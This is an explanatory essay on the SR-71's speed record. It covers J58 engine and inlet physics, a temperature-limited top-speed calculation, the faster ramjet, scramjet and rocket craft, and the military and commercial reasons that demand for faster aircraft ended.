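Pratt & Whitney had started the J58 in 1956 for a Navy aircraft that would reach Mach 3 for several seconds at a time. William Brown, an engineering manager at the company, described the redesign in a paper that appears in Studies in Intelligence's *About an Airplane*. His team could keep only the engine's basic size and the aerodynamics of its compressor and turbine. He knew of no part, "down to the last cotter key", that they could make from the same material as before. The table below uses Law's figures to compare the new requirements with Pratt & Whitney's experience of its earlier production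 engines.

| | J57 and J75 engines | J58 |
|---|---|---|
| Air entering the compressor, maximum | 121 °C | 427 °C |
| Gas entering the turbine, continuous | 843 °C | 1,093 °C |
| Fuel entering the engine, maximum | 43 to 54 °C | 177 °C |
| Oil entering the engine, maximum | 121 °C | 288 °C |
| Time at Mach 2 or above | 15 minutes (J75) | continuous at Mach 3 |

### How the inlet slows the air

A compressor needs air at about Mach 0.4, however fast the aircraft flies. The inlet has to slow the air from Mach 3.2 to that speed while losing as little of its pressure as possible. In *How Supersonic Inlets Work* (2014), the Lockheed engineer J. Thomas Anderson calculates that air brought to rest without losses would have 49 times the outside pressure at Mach 3.2, 7.8 times at Mach 2 and 1.5 times at an airliner's speed.

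One strong shock wave loses much more pressure than several weak ones. A single shock slowing the air from Mach 3.2 would preserve only about 28% of the available pressure. The SR-71's inlet therefore has a pointed cone, the spike, in its mouth. The spike creates slanting shock waves that slow the air in stages as the passage around it narrows. Just behind the narrowest point, the throat, a final shock at right angles to the flow makes the air subsonic, and the passage then widens, which slows the air further. At cruise the inlet multiplies the outside pressure by about 40, according to Law, so it preserves roughly 80% of what is available.

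The angle of the shock waves changes as the aircraft speeds up, so an inlet with a fixed shape would work well at only one speed. The spike stays fully forward up to Mach 1.6. By Mach 3.2 it has moved back 26 inches (66 cm), which more than doubles the area of the airstream the inlet captures and halves the area of the throat.

The airflow also has to match what the engine can take. In a subsonic inlet, pressure waves travel forward from the engine and push surplus air aside before it enters. These waves travel at the speed of sound, so they cannot move upstream against a supersonic flow, and the same amount of air keeps arriving even when the engine takes less. A computer monitors the pressure and controls a ring of small doors behind the throat that let out the surplus.

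When the doors did not react fast enough, the final shock wave jumped forward out of the inlet, which is called an "unstart". According to Anderson, the pressure and airflow then fell to about a quarter of their normal values. The engine on that side lost most of its thrust, and because it sat halfway along the wing, the aircraft swung violently sideways. Johnson's team fitted sensors that moved the rudder by 9° within 0.15 seconds. Brown recalled that pilots kept reporting the unstart on the wrong side, because the stabilising system corrected slightly too much. Later controls restarted both inlets automatically, whichever one had failed.

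### The J58 engine

The inlet delivers air at high pressure but also at nearly the full stagnation temperature, and hot air is hard to compress. The J58's compressor raised the pressure eightfold on the ground, but by a rough calculation it would raise it only about threefold at the same rotational speed with air entering at 427 °C. The air reaching the rear stages is then much less dense than those stages were designed for. It speeds up until the flow there chokes, and the blades at the front begin to stall.

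Robert Abernethy, an engineer at Pratt & Whitney, found a way around this. Six large tubes take some of the air from behind the fourth of the compressor's nine stages, carry it along the outside of the engine and release it into the afterburner. This leaves less air for the rear stages to compress. Langston says that at cruise the design gives 22% more airflow, 19% more thrust and a 20% fuel saving. The bypassed air also cools the walls of the afterburner.

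An afterburner is a pipe behind the turbine where extra fuel burns in oxygen left over from the main burners. Most fighters use theirs in short bursts, but the J58 had to keep its afterburner lit throughout cruise.

The reason is that the gas entering the turbine can be no hotter than 1,093 °C. According to Law, air enters the main burners at up to 760 °C at high speed, so they can heat it by only another 333 degrees. At take-off the air leaves the compressor at about 290 °C, so the burners can heat it by some 800 degrees. At cruise the turbine uses most of the small gain to drive the compressor, and the gas reaches the afterburner at about the pressure it had when it entered the engine. There are no spinning blades behind the afterburner, so the gas there can reach about 1,760 °C. A nozzle that opens wider as the aircraft speeds up then accelerates the gas from about Mach 0.4 to more than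 Mach 3.

### Why the J58 is still a turbojet

At cruise, the J58 gets most of its compression from forward speed and most of its useful heating from the afterburner, and some of the air bypasses the main burners and the turbine. Langston therefore writes that the engine "approximates a ramjet" and calls it a combined-cycle engine.

The FAI is right to list the J58 as a turbojet, because its compressor and turbine kept turning at every speed and the engine could not have worked without them. A true combined-cycle engine can shut off its turbojet and run as a ramjet. Business Insider quotes a NASA description in which, at high speed, air bypassed the engines and went directly to the afterburners, but the engineers' own papers do not support this. The bypass tubes begin behind the fourth compressor stage, so air has to pass through the first four stages to reach them. Some cooling air does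 flow around the whole engine, but it joins the exhaust in the nozzle, behind the afterburner.

Popular accounts also cite the shares of thrust as evidence for a ramjet. At Mach 2.2, Law attributes 13% of the thrust to the inlet, 73% to the engine and 14% to the nozzle. At cruise, the inlet provides 54%, the engine 17% and the nozzle 29%.

These percentages show where the thrust acts on the aircraft, not where its energy comes from. Behind the throat, air at about 25 pounds per square inch (1.7 atmospheres) above the outside pressure pushes forward on the back of the spike. Over the inlet's full area of 18.7 square feet (1.7 m²), that pressure would produce a force of about 67,000 lb (300 kN), twice the engine's take-off thrust. The same air also pushes backwards on the front of the engine, which cancels much of this force. The inlet's share of the thrust therefore depends on where one draws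 the line between inlet and engine.

Burning fuel supplies the SR-71's thrust, even when the force reaches the airframe through the inlet, just as a rower supplies the push that reaches a boat's hull through the oarlocks. Without fuel, the air would leave more slowly than it came in, so the inlet and everything behind it would only cause drag.

### Calculating the top speed

Pratt & Whitney would not guarantee the engine if the air entering the compressor was hotter than 427 °C, according to The National Interest's *The SR-71 Blackbird Could Hit Mach 3.49 (But There Is a Catch)*. That figure is 700 K, and slowing the air in the inlet does not cool it, so the stagnation temperature must not exceed 700 K. With outside air at 217 K, the highest permitted Mach number is

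*M* = √((700/217 − 1)/0.2) = 3.34.

Sound travels at 1,063 km/h in that air, so the top speed is about 3,550 km/h. The record is 0.6% lower.

This close match is partly luck. The standard atmosphere is about five degrees warmer at 25 km, near the SR-71's usual altitude, which lowers the estimate to 3,530 km/h. Allowing for the higher heat capacity of hot air raises it by about 40 km/h. With either correction or both, the estimate is within 2% of the record.

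The same method works less well for an earlier engine. The table's 121 °C limit for the J75 corresponds to Mach 2.02, or about 2,150 km/h. But in 1959 Joseph Rogers set the record at 2,456 km/h, 14% faster, in a J75-powered Convair F-106A. At that speed, the air entering the engine would have reached about 175 °C. Engineers set such limits for regular use, and an aircraft can exceed them briefly if its owner accepts the risk.

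The calculation is also partly circular, because Pratt & Whitney's 427 °C compressor limit followed from the speed the aircraft was meant to reach. Lockheed and the CIA wanted it to cruise at Mach 3.2, where the air reaches 388 °C, and the engineers designed for that temperature with a small margin. Anyone who knew the specification in 1960 could have calculated the aircraft's top speed to within a few per cent. To forecast that the absolute speed record would stop there, they would also have needed to know that nobody would order an engine with a higher limit.

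Recent progress suggested that someone might build an engine that tolerated hotter inlet air. The step from the J75 to the J58 had raised the permitted inlet temperature by 306 °C, and another increase of that size would have allowed 733 °C, or about Mach 4.3. Such an engine would have needed a much better turbine, because its compressor would have heated the air to nearly the J58's turbine limit before any fuel burned. Turbines have since improved through decades of research on cooling, and Langston reports that the blades of the F135, the F-35 fighter's engine, work in gas at 1,982 °C, well above the melting point of their metal.

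Outsiders had less information. They could calculate every temperature in the first table and infer that aluminium aircraft would struggle beyond Mach 2.5 and titanium ones somewhere between Mach 3 and 4. The engine's limit was harder to find. A 1973 technical paper on the propulsion system covered speeds only up to Mach 3 for security reasons, according to Law. Johnson and Brown gave the 427 °C figure in their 1981 papers.

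Scott Alexander's argument that a smart engineer could have predicted the halt is therefore half right. An engineer with the specification could have calculated a limit of about 3,550 km/h, but only for one turbojet. The limit does not apply to ramjets, which have no compressor or turbine to overheat and have flown well above Mach 4.

In his 1981 paper, Johnson forecast that the SR-71, which he called by far the fastest aircraft in service, would remain so "for a long time to come". He gave no date or reason.

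### How much faster the airframe could go

According to Merlin's fact list, structural temperatures limited the Blackbirds' speed, and the maximum design cruise was Mach 3.2. The engine could also have been a limit, since the designers had no reason to make the airframe much more heat-resistant than the engine, or the other way round. If both were limits, a better engine alone would not have been enough to raise the record.

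The inlet had some margin, and Lockheed tested a model of it in a wind tunnel at up to Mach 3.5. David Peters, a former SR-71 pilot, put the actual limit at about Mach 3.55 in an interview reported by The National Interest. At that speed the fully retracted spike can no longer hold the shock wave in place, and the shock begins to disturb the flow over the wing's control surfaces. In standard air, Mach 3.55 is about 3,770 km/h, only 7% above the record, and the air would enter the engine at 491 °C.

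Peters also said that the aircraft could reach Mach 3.49 in cold weather, which is consistent with the engine limit if the outside air is about −69 °C. But cold air raises the permitted Mach number much more than the speed, because sound travels more slowly in it. At that temperature, Mach 3.49 is about 3,595 km/h, less than 2% above the record.

The temperature limit may have been flexible. Particle.news' *SR-71 Was Cleared to Exceed Mach 3.4 During Libya Bomb-Damage Runs* summarises a report on a book in which the aviation writer Paul Crickmore says crews over Libya had permission to let the inlet temperature reach 450 °C. In standard air this would allow Mach 3.41, or about 3,630 km/h, 3% above the record. The account is third-hand, and Merlin's list of the fastest known flights contains nothing above Mach 3.32. Still, the speeds that pilots describe fit the temperature formula and are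 all within a few per cent of the official figure.

NASA quietly began a project in the summer of 2026 to return an SR-71 to flight, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Asked Several Former SR-71A Staffers To Help Secret Restart* (2026). *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) reports that NASA removed its aircraft no. 844 from display at its Armstrong centre in California. That aircraft made the last Blackbird flight in October 1999, at Mach 3.21. *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) states that the airframe can exceed its known top speed and that NASA may have good reason to try this with new engines.

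To reach Mach 4, the aircraft would probably need more than new engines. If Peters is right about the spike, it would also need a new inlet. The stagnation temperature would be 638 °C, about 250 degrees higher than at the design cruising speed, so the titanium skin would become too weak in sustained flight. A short dash is more plausible, because the skin would have less time to heat up. At Mach 4 an aircraft crosses a 25 km course in 21 seconds, though accelerating and slowing down would take much longer.

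Breaking the record would require much less. The FAI requires a new record to beat the old one by 1%, which means flying at about 3,565 km/h. With outside air at −61 °C, the J58's old temperature limit of 427 °C would just allow that speed.

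## 1951 to 2026: ramjets, rockets and scramjets that flew faster

On 17 April 1958 the Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed American test craft with a ramjet, reached 4,637 km/h. That was 31% faster than Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew in the SR-71 eighteen years later. Their record of 3,529.56 km/h is therefore not a physical ceiling for flight in the atmosphere, even for aircraft with air-breathing engines.

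The table below lists the X-7 and five other craft that have flown faster than the record. Spacecraft returning from orbit are faster still, but they gain most of their speed above the atmosphere.

| Craft | Fastest flight | Engine | Speed | Time under power | Launch | Crew | Why it does not hold the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-7 | 1958 | ramjet | Mach 4.31 (4,637 km/h) | 71 s | bomber, then rocket | none | air launch, no crew |
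| X-15A-2 | 1967 | rocket | Mach 6.7 (7,274 km/h) | 141 s | bomber | one pilot | air launch |
| ASALM | 1979 | ramjet | Mach 5.5 (about 5,800 km/h) | – | aircraft, then rocket | none | air launch, no crew |
| X-43A | 2004 | scramjet | Mach 9.6 (about 11,000 km/h) | about 10 s | bomber, then rocket | none | air launch, no crew |
| X-51A | 2013 | scramjet | Mach 5.1 (about 5,400 km/h) | 210 s | bomber, then rocket | none | air launch, no crew |
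| Talon-A | since 2024 | rocket | above Mach 5 (over 5,300 km/h) | – | carrier aircraft | none | air launch, no crew |

### How a ramjet works

A ramjet is a tube without a compressor or turbine. A cone in the inlet, as in the SR-71, helps slow the incoming air to subsonic speed. Spray bars add fuel, a flame holder keeps the flame from blowing out, and the hot gas leaves through a nozzle faster than the air came in. In *The X-43A Flight Research Program*, Peebles traces the idea to René Lorin's theoretical work in France before the First World War.

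When a ramjet is at rest, nothing compresses the air inside it, so burning fuel would push hot gas out of both ends. Even at Mach 0.5, the aircraft's motion raises the air pressure by at most 19%.

In an ideal ramjet, each kilogram of air per second produces a thrust of

*v*(√(*T*_b/*T*₀) − 1),

where *v* is the flight speed, *T*₀ is the stagnation temperature of the air and *T*_b is the temperature after the fuel has burned. An engine without losses returns the air to its original Mach number, and at a given Mach number the speed of a gas rises with the square root of its temperature.

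The thrust is zero at rest (*v* = 0). It also falls to zero when the air arrives as hot as the burned gas is allowed to get. The table below assumes outside air at 217 K and a limit of 2,400 K (2,127 °C) for the burned gas.

| Mach number | Air temperature before burning | Ideal thrust per kg of air per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −56 °C | 0 N |
| 1 | −13 °C | 600 N |
| 2 | 117 °C | 870 N |
| 3 | 334 °C | 870 N |
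| 4 | 638 °C | 740 N |
| 5 | 1,030 °C | 530 N |
| 6 | 1,506 °C | 290 N |
| 7 | 2,070 °C | 20 N |

A real ramjet produces less thrust because its inlet loses pressure, and some of that thrust has to overcome the craft's drag. But the air at Mach 6 is about 150 degrees cooler than in the table.

Burning less fuel can keep the engine from overheating, but it also reduces thrust. NASA's *Facing the Heat Barrier* (2023) explains that at still higher speeds, the heat breaks molecules apart and combustion cannot finish. Much of the fuel's energy then goes into splitting molecules, and the engine loses that energy unless the molecules recombine before leaving the nozzle. Peebles puts the ramjet's limit at about Mach 6, far above the J58's Mach 3.3.

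### The X-7 and ASALM

The X-7 first flew in April 1951. A bomber carried it up, and a solid-fuel rocket then accelerated it until its ramjet could take over. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments and Milestones*, it came down nose first under a parachute and stuck in the ground on a long spike, so engineers could pull it out and reuse it.

Lockheed built the X-7 of steel to fly at Mach 3. On 29 August 1957 it reached Mach 3.95 after its ramjet ran for 91 seconds. Temperature-sensitive paint showed that parts of the craft had passed 316 °C, and the heat damaged the inside of the engine. The stagnation temperature at that speed is about 620 °C, so the steel would probably have become much hotter in a longer flight.

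On the record flight of April 1958, a B-50 bomber released the X-7 at 28,500 feet (8.7 km). The rocket took it to Mach 1.99, and the ramjet then more than doubled its speed in 70.9 seconds. Three seconds after it reached Mach 4.31, the thrust dropped sharply, apparently because the tailpipe had failed, and the craft broke up.

NASA's description of this as a record for air-breathing engines "that stands to this day" is out of date, because an American missile, the Advanced Strategic Air-Launched Missile (ASALM), flew faster by accident. Its solid-fuel rocket burned first, and once that fuel was gone, covers came off the intake and the ramjet used the same chamber for combustion.

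The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists seven test flights between October 1979 and May 1980. In one, the missile accelerated past its planned speed and reached Mach 5.5 at 40,000 feet (12.2 km). The blog exrocketman (2021) attributes this to a runaway throttle on the first flight and gives a speed of about Mach 6. The lower figure fits better with NASA's *X-43A Hyper-X*, which credits the earlier air-breathing record to a ramjet missile that flew slightly above Mach 5. Even Mach 5.5 is about 65% faster than the SR-71's record.

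Scott Alexander was therefore wrong that ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet had passed that speed by 1957, and their limit is nearly twice as high.

Ramjets can run for longer than they did on the X-7's short flights. In January 1958 a Navaho, an American cruise missile with two ramjets, covered 1,237 miles (1,991 km) in 42 minutes. It averaged about 2,840 km/h and spent half an hour in steady cruise. The engines went out only after a sharp turn disturbed the air entering one inlet.

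Ramjets nevertheless remained mostly in missiles and target drones. Peebles explains that a ramjet fighter would have needed a turbojet to take off, whose extra weight would have cancelled much or all of the gain. A missile can launch with a rocket that burns out in seconds, and it does not need to return.

### How a scramjet avoids the heat

A scramjet slows the incoming air only partly. Bringing air almost to rest from Mach 7 would heat it to about 1,800 °C, but slowing it to Mach 2.5 heats it to only about 770 °C. The rest of the energy remains in the air's motion, so burning fuel can still raise the temperature considerably.

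In September 1958, Richard Weber and John MacKay of NACA published the first analysis of what a scramjet would need. They found that it would be more efficient than a ramjet above Mach 5. That year, Fred Billig and G. L. Dugger of Johns Hopkins University obtained thrust from a small model in a Mach 5 airstream.

A scramjet also uses far less propellant than a rocket because it takes its oxygen from the air. Engineers measure this efficiency as specific impulse, the number of seconds an engine can produce thrust equal to the weight of the propellant it uses. Peebles gives just over 400 seconds for a rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen. A hydrogen scramjet could in theory exceed 3,000 seconds at Mach 7 and 2,000 at Mach 10.

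The drawback is that the fuel has very little time to mix and burn. In the Mach 7 example, the air moves through the engine at about 1,600 m/s and crosses a combustion chamber one metre long in 0.6 milliseconds. In a ramjet at Mach 4 that slows the air to Mach 0.3, the air takes about 6 milliseconds to cross the same distance. *X-51A Waverider achieves history in final flight* (Mayer, 2013) compares ignition in a scramjet to lighting a match in a hurricane.

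Net thrust also becomes harder to produce as speed rises, because it depends on the difference between the speed of the exhaust and the speed of the incoming air. If burning fuel adds 1.4 megajoules of kinetic energy to each kilogram of air, air that enters at Mach 3 (886 m/s) leaves at 1,893 m/s, a gain of 1,007 m/s. At 3,130 m/s, roughly the speed of the fastest scramjet flight, the same energy adds only 419 m/s.

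Losses therefore matter much more at higher speeds. If shock waves and friction use up 10% of the incoming air's kinetic energy, the engine loses 2% of its thrust at Mach 3 but a third of it at 3,130 m/s. The remaining thrust still has to overcome the craft's drag.

In ground tests between 1971 and 1973, NASA's Hypersonic Research Engine burned only 48% of its fuel in the combustion chamber, and its own drag cancelled its thrust.

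Confidence had been much higher in the 1960s. In a 1964 lecture, Antonio Ferri, a leading advocate of scramjets, said engineers had reached a "complete understanding" of supersonic combustion. When someone asked about this, he said he meant only simplified models of the flow, and that the real process was "too complex to be calculated".

### The X-15 at Mach 6.7

NASA had planned to test the research engine in flight under the X-15 rocket plane. Wind tunnels of the time could not properly reproduce flight at Mach 7 or 8, because they had to heat the air by burning fuel in it, which added water vapour.

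The second X-15 had turned over in an emergency landing in November 1962. The manufacturer rebuilt it for about $5 million with external fuel tanks, so it could reach Mach 8 and carry the engine. Engineers covered the rebuilt aircraft, the X-15A-2, with an ablator, a coating that absorbs heat as it chars and wears away.

On 3 October 1967 William Knight flew this aircraft with a dummy of the engine on a pylon under its tail. A B-52 released him at Mach 0.82 and 45,000 feet (13.7 km). *Flight Planning and Conduct of the X-15A-2 Envelope Expansion Program* (Armstrong, 1969) reports that the rocket burned for 141 seconds and took Knight to Mach 6.7.

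Shock waves from the dummy engine struck the pylon and concentrated heat there. Part of the pylon melted, although it was made of Inconel X, a nickel alloy with a melting point of about 1,430 °C. In *Flight Experience with Shock Impingement and Interference Heating*, Watts could reproduce the damage only by assuming nine times the normal heating on the pylon's front edge and seven times where it met the fuselage.

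The heat also set off three of the four explosive bolts that held the dummy engine. The last bolt broke as Knight turned to land, and the engine fell on a bombing range. A gas line had failed too, so Knight could not dump the remaining propellant and landed about 1,500 lb (680 kg) too heavy.

The ablative coating worked well on the rest of the aircraft, where peak temperatures were lower than engineers later calculated for the flight. The damage came from the shape of one attachment, so it does not show that Mach 6.7 was the airframe's limit. But repairing the coating after the previous flight had taken technicians about 700 hours.

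The X-15A-2 never flew again. NASA and the Air Force were still repairing it when budget cuts ended its programme. Knight had shut the engine down with propellant left, so nobody found out how fast the aircraft could go.

Flight at these speeds was also dangerous for the pilot. In November 1967 Michael Adams lost control of another X-15 and entered a spin at Mach 5. He recovered from the spin, but a fault in the control system then shook the aircraft so violently that it broke up at Mach 3.9, killing him.

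### Scramjets in flight

NASA did not test a complete scramjet craft in flight until 2004. The X-43A was 12 feet (3.7 m) long and burned hydrogen. A B-52 carried it up, and a Pegasus rocket then accelerated it to the test speed before separating from it.

The first attempt, in June 2001, failed when the rocket went out of control. On 27 March 2004 the second X-43A reached Mach 6.8, and on 16 November the third reached Mach 9.6. Each engine ran for about ten seconds. Each craft then glided for several minutes and fell into the Pacific, as planned. The programme cost about $230 million.

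According to NASA, the thrust was close to the design value on both flights. It was enough to accelerate the craft at Mach 6.8 but only enough to hold its speed at Mach 9.6. This fits the calculation above, although the engines also differed slightly.

During its ten seconds under power in March, the X-43A covered about 22 km, less than a single run over the SR-71's record course.

The US Air Force's X-51A ran for much longer and used a hydrocarbon fuel, which is easier to store and handle than hydrogen. On 1 May 2013 a B-52 released it at 50,000 feet (15.2 km), and a rocket took it to Mach 4.8 in 26 seconds. The scramjet then ran for 210 seconds until it ran out of fuel (Mowry, *Edwards flight testers essential to X-51A Waverider success*).

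The three earlier X-51A flights had gone less well. In 2010 the craft flew for 143 seconds on scramjet power, in 2011 the engine stalled, and in 2012 a fin failed before the engine could be tested. The four flights cost about $300 million.

The X-51A's scramjet burned steadily for three and a half minutes, which showed that engineers could solve the mixing problem, at least near Mach 5. Its top speed of Mach 5.1 was less impressive, because the rocket supplied nearly all of it and the ASALM had flown faster with an ordinary ramjet.

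Another American scramjet, a missile-like test craft, launched from the ground on top of a booster rocket, so it also did not take off under its own power. Flight International reports that it flew at 1,615 m/s (5,814 km/h) for 15 seconds on hydrocarbon fuel.

### Talon-A

The American company Stratolaunch returned to rockets with Talon-A, an uncrewed test craft 28 feet (8.5 m) long. A carrier aircraft drops it over the Pacific, and it lands on a runway. Albon (2025), in *Stratolaunch hits milestone with fully reusable hypersonic testbed*, reports that Talon-A passed Mach 5 and landed safely in December 2024 and again in March 2025. The United States had not flown a recoverable aircraft that fast since the X-15.

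In July 2026, Stratolaunch announced that Talon-A had made more than ten flights above Mach 5, several of them with the same vehicle (Stratolaunch, 2026). The company then had two Talon-As and two carrier aircraft, a Boeing 747 and the custom-built Roc. It has since bought a Boeing 777 as a third carrier, with modifications due in 2027 (Comoglio, 2026, *Stratolaunch Acquires Boeing 777-200ER as Third Carrier Aircraft*).

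Some customers are therefore willing to pay for repeated flights at these speeds. They mostly want to test sensors and materials, according to *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone* (Wall, 2026). The US Missile Defense Agency used a March 2026 flight for one of its experiments. These flights don't require a pilot or a craft that can take off by itself.

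### What a record flight would still require

No craft in the table has taken off from a runway, accelerated past 3,565 km/h and landed again. The ramjets and scramjets did not power the early part of their flights. The X-7's engine took over at Mach 2, the ASALM's at about Mach 2.5 and the X-51A's at Mach 4.8. A crewed aircraft would need a second engine for lower speeds or a combined-cycle engine that works at both low and high speeds.

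It would also need an inlet that works at every speed along the way, as the SR-71's does. NASA avoided this problem by building each X-43A for one speed, so the Mach 7 and Mach 10 versions had slightly different shapes.

None of the ramjet and scramjet craft in the table flew under power for as long as four minutes. An aircraft that spent ten or twenty minutes at Mach 4 would also heat up much more thoroughly, and it would have to keep its pilot cool and be fit to fly again.

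Rockets avoid the problem of low speed because they produce full thrust at rest. They also seem to have enough energy to take off from a runway and reach 3,565 km/h. An aircraft at that speed and an altitude of 25 km has about 0.74 megajoules of kinetic and potential energy per kilogram. The X-15A-2 gained almost three times as much after the B-52 released it. Taking off from a runway would require a larger wing, stronger wheels and a climb through denser air, but the X-15A-2's margin was large.

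The FAI's requirement of one run in each direction is harder for a rocket plane to meet than for a jet. The SR-71 took about nine minutes to reverse direction at record speed, while the X-15A-2 used up nearly all its propellant in 141 seconds. A rocket pilot would have to slow down after the first run, turn, and accelerate again, so the aircraft would have to carry the second run's propellant throughout the first.

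## 1961 to 2003: why governments and airlines stopped paying for speed

By 1967 engineers had flown ramjets and rocket planes well past 3,500 km/h, so building a faster record aircraft depended more on finding a buyer than on a new discovery. Air forces had paid for speed because they wanted bombers that could outrun defences and fighters that could catch bombers. Intelligence agencies wanted to photograph hostile countries without losing the pilot, and airlines wanted shorter journeys. Each of these customers stopped buying faster aircraft between President Kennedy's decision on the B-70 bomber in March 1961 and Concorde's last passenger flight in October 2003.

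### Bombers and ballistic missiles

In 1954 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, asked for an aircraft with the range of the B-52 and the speed of the B-58, a supersonic bomber then in development. The first designs, described in Beatovich's *A Case Study of Manned Strategic Bomber Acquisition* (1990), could fly supersonically only in a dash near the target, after dropping wingtip fuel tanks that weighed 190,000 lb (86 tonnes) each. LeMay rejected these designs. A 1956 research paper showed that an aircraft could gain extra lift from its own shock wave, and North American Aviation used this finding to design a bomber that could fly at Mach 3 for the whole mission. The Air Force chose the design in December 1957, named it the B-70 and hoped to buy 250.

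Each B-70 was expected to cost about $24.5 million, more than three times as much as a B-52, and would have flown about three times as fast.

In December 1959 President Eisenhower cut the next year's B-70 budget from $365 million to $75 million, enough for two experimental aircraft. He released another $155 million shortly before the election of November 1960. During the campaign Kennedy complained, in *Statement by Senator John F. Kennedy on Development of the B-70*, that the government was still withholding $126 million that Congress had voted for the bomber, but less than five months later he cut the programme himself.

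Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, explained that the B-70 would not be available in numbers until well after 1965, when the United States would have many tested missiles in place. He added that an enemy could destroy the bomber more easily than a missile, on the ground and in the air. He asked for $220 million instead of $358 million and expected to save $1.4 billion over the whole programme. The Air Force eventually received two prototypes for about $1.5 billion.

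At its planned 2,000 mph (3,219 km/h), a B-70 would have needed about three hours to reach a target 10,000 km away. A B-52 would have needed about eleven hours, and a ballistic missile about half an hour. Supporters of bombers pointed out that commanders could recall a bomber, its crew could search for moving targets, and it could carry conventional bombs. These were advantages over a missile, but the B-52 had them too, and the Air Force already owned hundreds.

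Missile defences made Mach 3 bombers riskier, but the ballistic missile was the stronger reason not to buy them. Many accounts blame Soviet surface-to-air missiles for the B-70's end. Beatovich disagrees, because Eisenhower cut the programme five months before such a missile brought down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The dates are not conclusive, because the CIA had already expected Soviet missiles to reach the U-2's height. But the U-2 took about 16 minutes to cross 200 km of defended airspace, and a B-70 would have taken less than four. The SR-71 later flew for more than two decades without losing an aircraft to enemy fire.

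Congress wanted the B-70 more than either president did. It added $180 million in 1961, which the administration refused to spend. Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, then drafted a bill that would have ordered Kennedy to spend the money. Kennedy and Vinson met at the White House in March 1962, and Vinson withdrew the order the next day. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary and the only surviving witness, told Beatovich that neither man had changed his mind about the aircraft, but that they had agreed not to take the dispute to the Supreme Court.

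Later American bombers avoided defences by flying low or by being hard to see on radar. The B-1B flies lower and slower than the B-70, yet the Air Force spent $28 billion on a programme that delivered 100 of them, or $280 million each. American consumer prices rose about 3.6-fold between 1960 and 1985, so the B-70's estimated price would have been about $90 million in 1985 money. This comparison understates the B-70's cost, because its price was a forecast and left out most of the development cost. Even so, the Air Force could still pay for expensive bombers after it had stopped asking for faster ones.

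A fleet of B-70s would not have raised the speed record, because the bomber's planned speed was 3% below what the YF-12A reached in 1965. But cancelling the B-70 removed the only customer that planned to buy Mach 3 aircraft by the hundred, and that customer might later have paid for a faster engine.

### Spy planes and satellites

A spy satellite in low orbit travels at about 27,000 km/h, out of reach of ordinary anti-aircraft missiles, and has no pilot to capture. America's first successful one, Corona, returned its film in August 1960. In a single mission it photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the previous U-2 flights combined.

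The CIA still considered building aircraft faster than its A-12. In the mid-1960s it studied a General Dynamics design, under the name ISINGLASS, but decided that Soviet missiles could still threaten the aircraft. It also looked at a much faster rocket plane from McDonnell, which would have been costly and difficult to build. The CIA built neither, because satellites were already taking over reconnaissance. Even if built, the McDonnell plane could not have held the absolute speed record, because it would have launched from a B-52 instead of taking off by itself.

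The Air Force kept flying the SR-71, which had made 3,551 operational flights by the end of 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Going Nowhere Fast* (2011), or about 160 a year. SlashGear's *Why Did The US Air Force Retire The SR-71 Blackbird?* reports that Air Force Secretary Edward Aldridge put the yearly cost at $200 million to $300 million, while 19FortyFive, a defence website, attributes an estimate of $440 million to General Larry Welch, the Air Force's chief of staff. This is between $1.2 million and $2.7 million per operational flight. Both men wanted to spend the money on other aircraft, so their estimates, especially the higher one, need some caution.

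The Air Force retired its SR-71 fleet in January 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, offered to bring back three of the aircraft for about $100 million. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney refused, saying, "Once we let this damned airplane back in, we'll never get it back out." General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the American forces in the Gulf, asked for the SR-71 twice and did not get it. A Pentagon review after the war concluded that it would have been useful.

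Satellites could not fully replace the SR-71. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Loath to Open Blackbird's Cage* (1995) explains that foreign armies knew when satellites would pass and could hide equipment, whereas an SR-71 could arrive without warning. Cheney had justified retiring the SR-71 partly on the grounds that a secret uncrewed jet would do the same job, but the Pentagon never completed that jet.

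Congress therefore provided $100 million for 1995 to bring back the SR-71. The Pentagon spent $62 million of it, and two aircraft returned to duty. Lockheed's plan for that year cost $79.4 million and included one month abroad with ten operational flights, or almost $8 million a flight. Officials complained that the pictures cost $1 million each and that the cameras could not send them to the ground during the flight. In 1996 the Air Force turned down requests for flights over Bosnia and, probably, North Korea. In 1997 it objected to two flights to search for drug laboratories in Latin America, which did not take place.

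Congress had meanwhile voted another $39 million for the SR-71. The Air Force last flew the aircraft on 10 October 1997, and President Clinton struck out the programme's funding four days later. The Supreme Court overturned his power to do so in June 1998, but *Air Force retiring SR-71 Blackbirds* (Air Force News, 1998) records that the Pentagon had by then approved permanent retirement.

Military commanders kept asking for the SR-71, but they did not pay for it from their own budgets. Their requests show that they valued the flights, but not that they valued each one at $1 million or $8 million. The critics did not complain that the aircraft was too slow, so a Mach 4 successor with the same cameras and a higher running cost would have resolved none of their objections.

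### Fighters

The F-104 of 1958 and the F-4 Phantom of the early 1960s could reach about Mach 2.2, and the F-15 of the 1970s about Mach 2.5. Most later American fighters have been slower. The F-16 and the F-22 reach about Mach 2, and the F-35, which entered service in 2015, reaches Mach 1.6.

An interceptor has to be fast to catch fast bombers. The United States had planned a Mach 3 interceptor, the F-108, but cancelled it in September 1959. The Soviet bomber fleet that Americans had feared in the 1950s turned out not to exist, and no fighter could reach Soviet ballistic missiles.

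Against other fighters, high speed is a mixed blessing because a fast aircraft turns in a much wider circle. The radius is

*r* = *v*²/(*g*√(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the force on the pilot in multiples of normal weight and *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 5 g in the stratosphere, a fighter at Mach 0.9 turns with a radius of 1.5 km. At Mach 2 the radius is 7.2 km, and half a turn takes 39 seconds instead of 17. Flight at Mach 2 also requires the afterburner in most fighters, which can empty the tanks in minutes. Over Vietnam, pilots of Mach 2 fighters did most of their fighting near or below the speed of sound.

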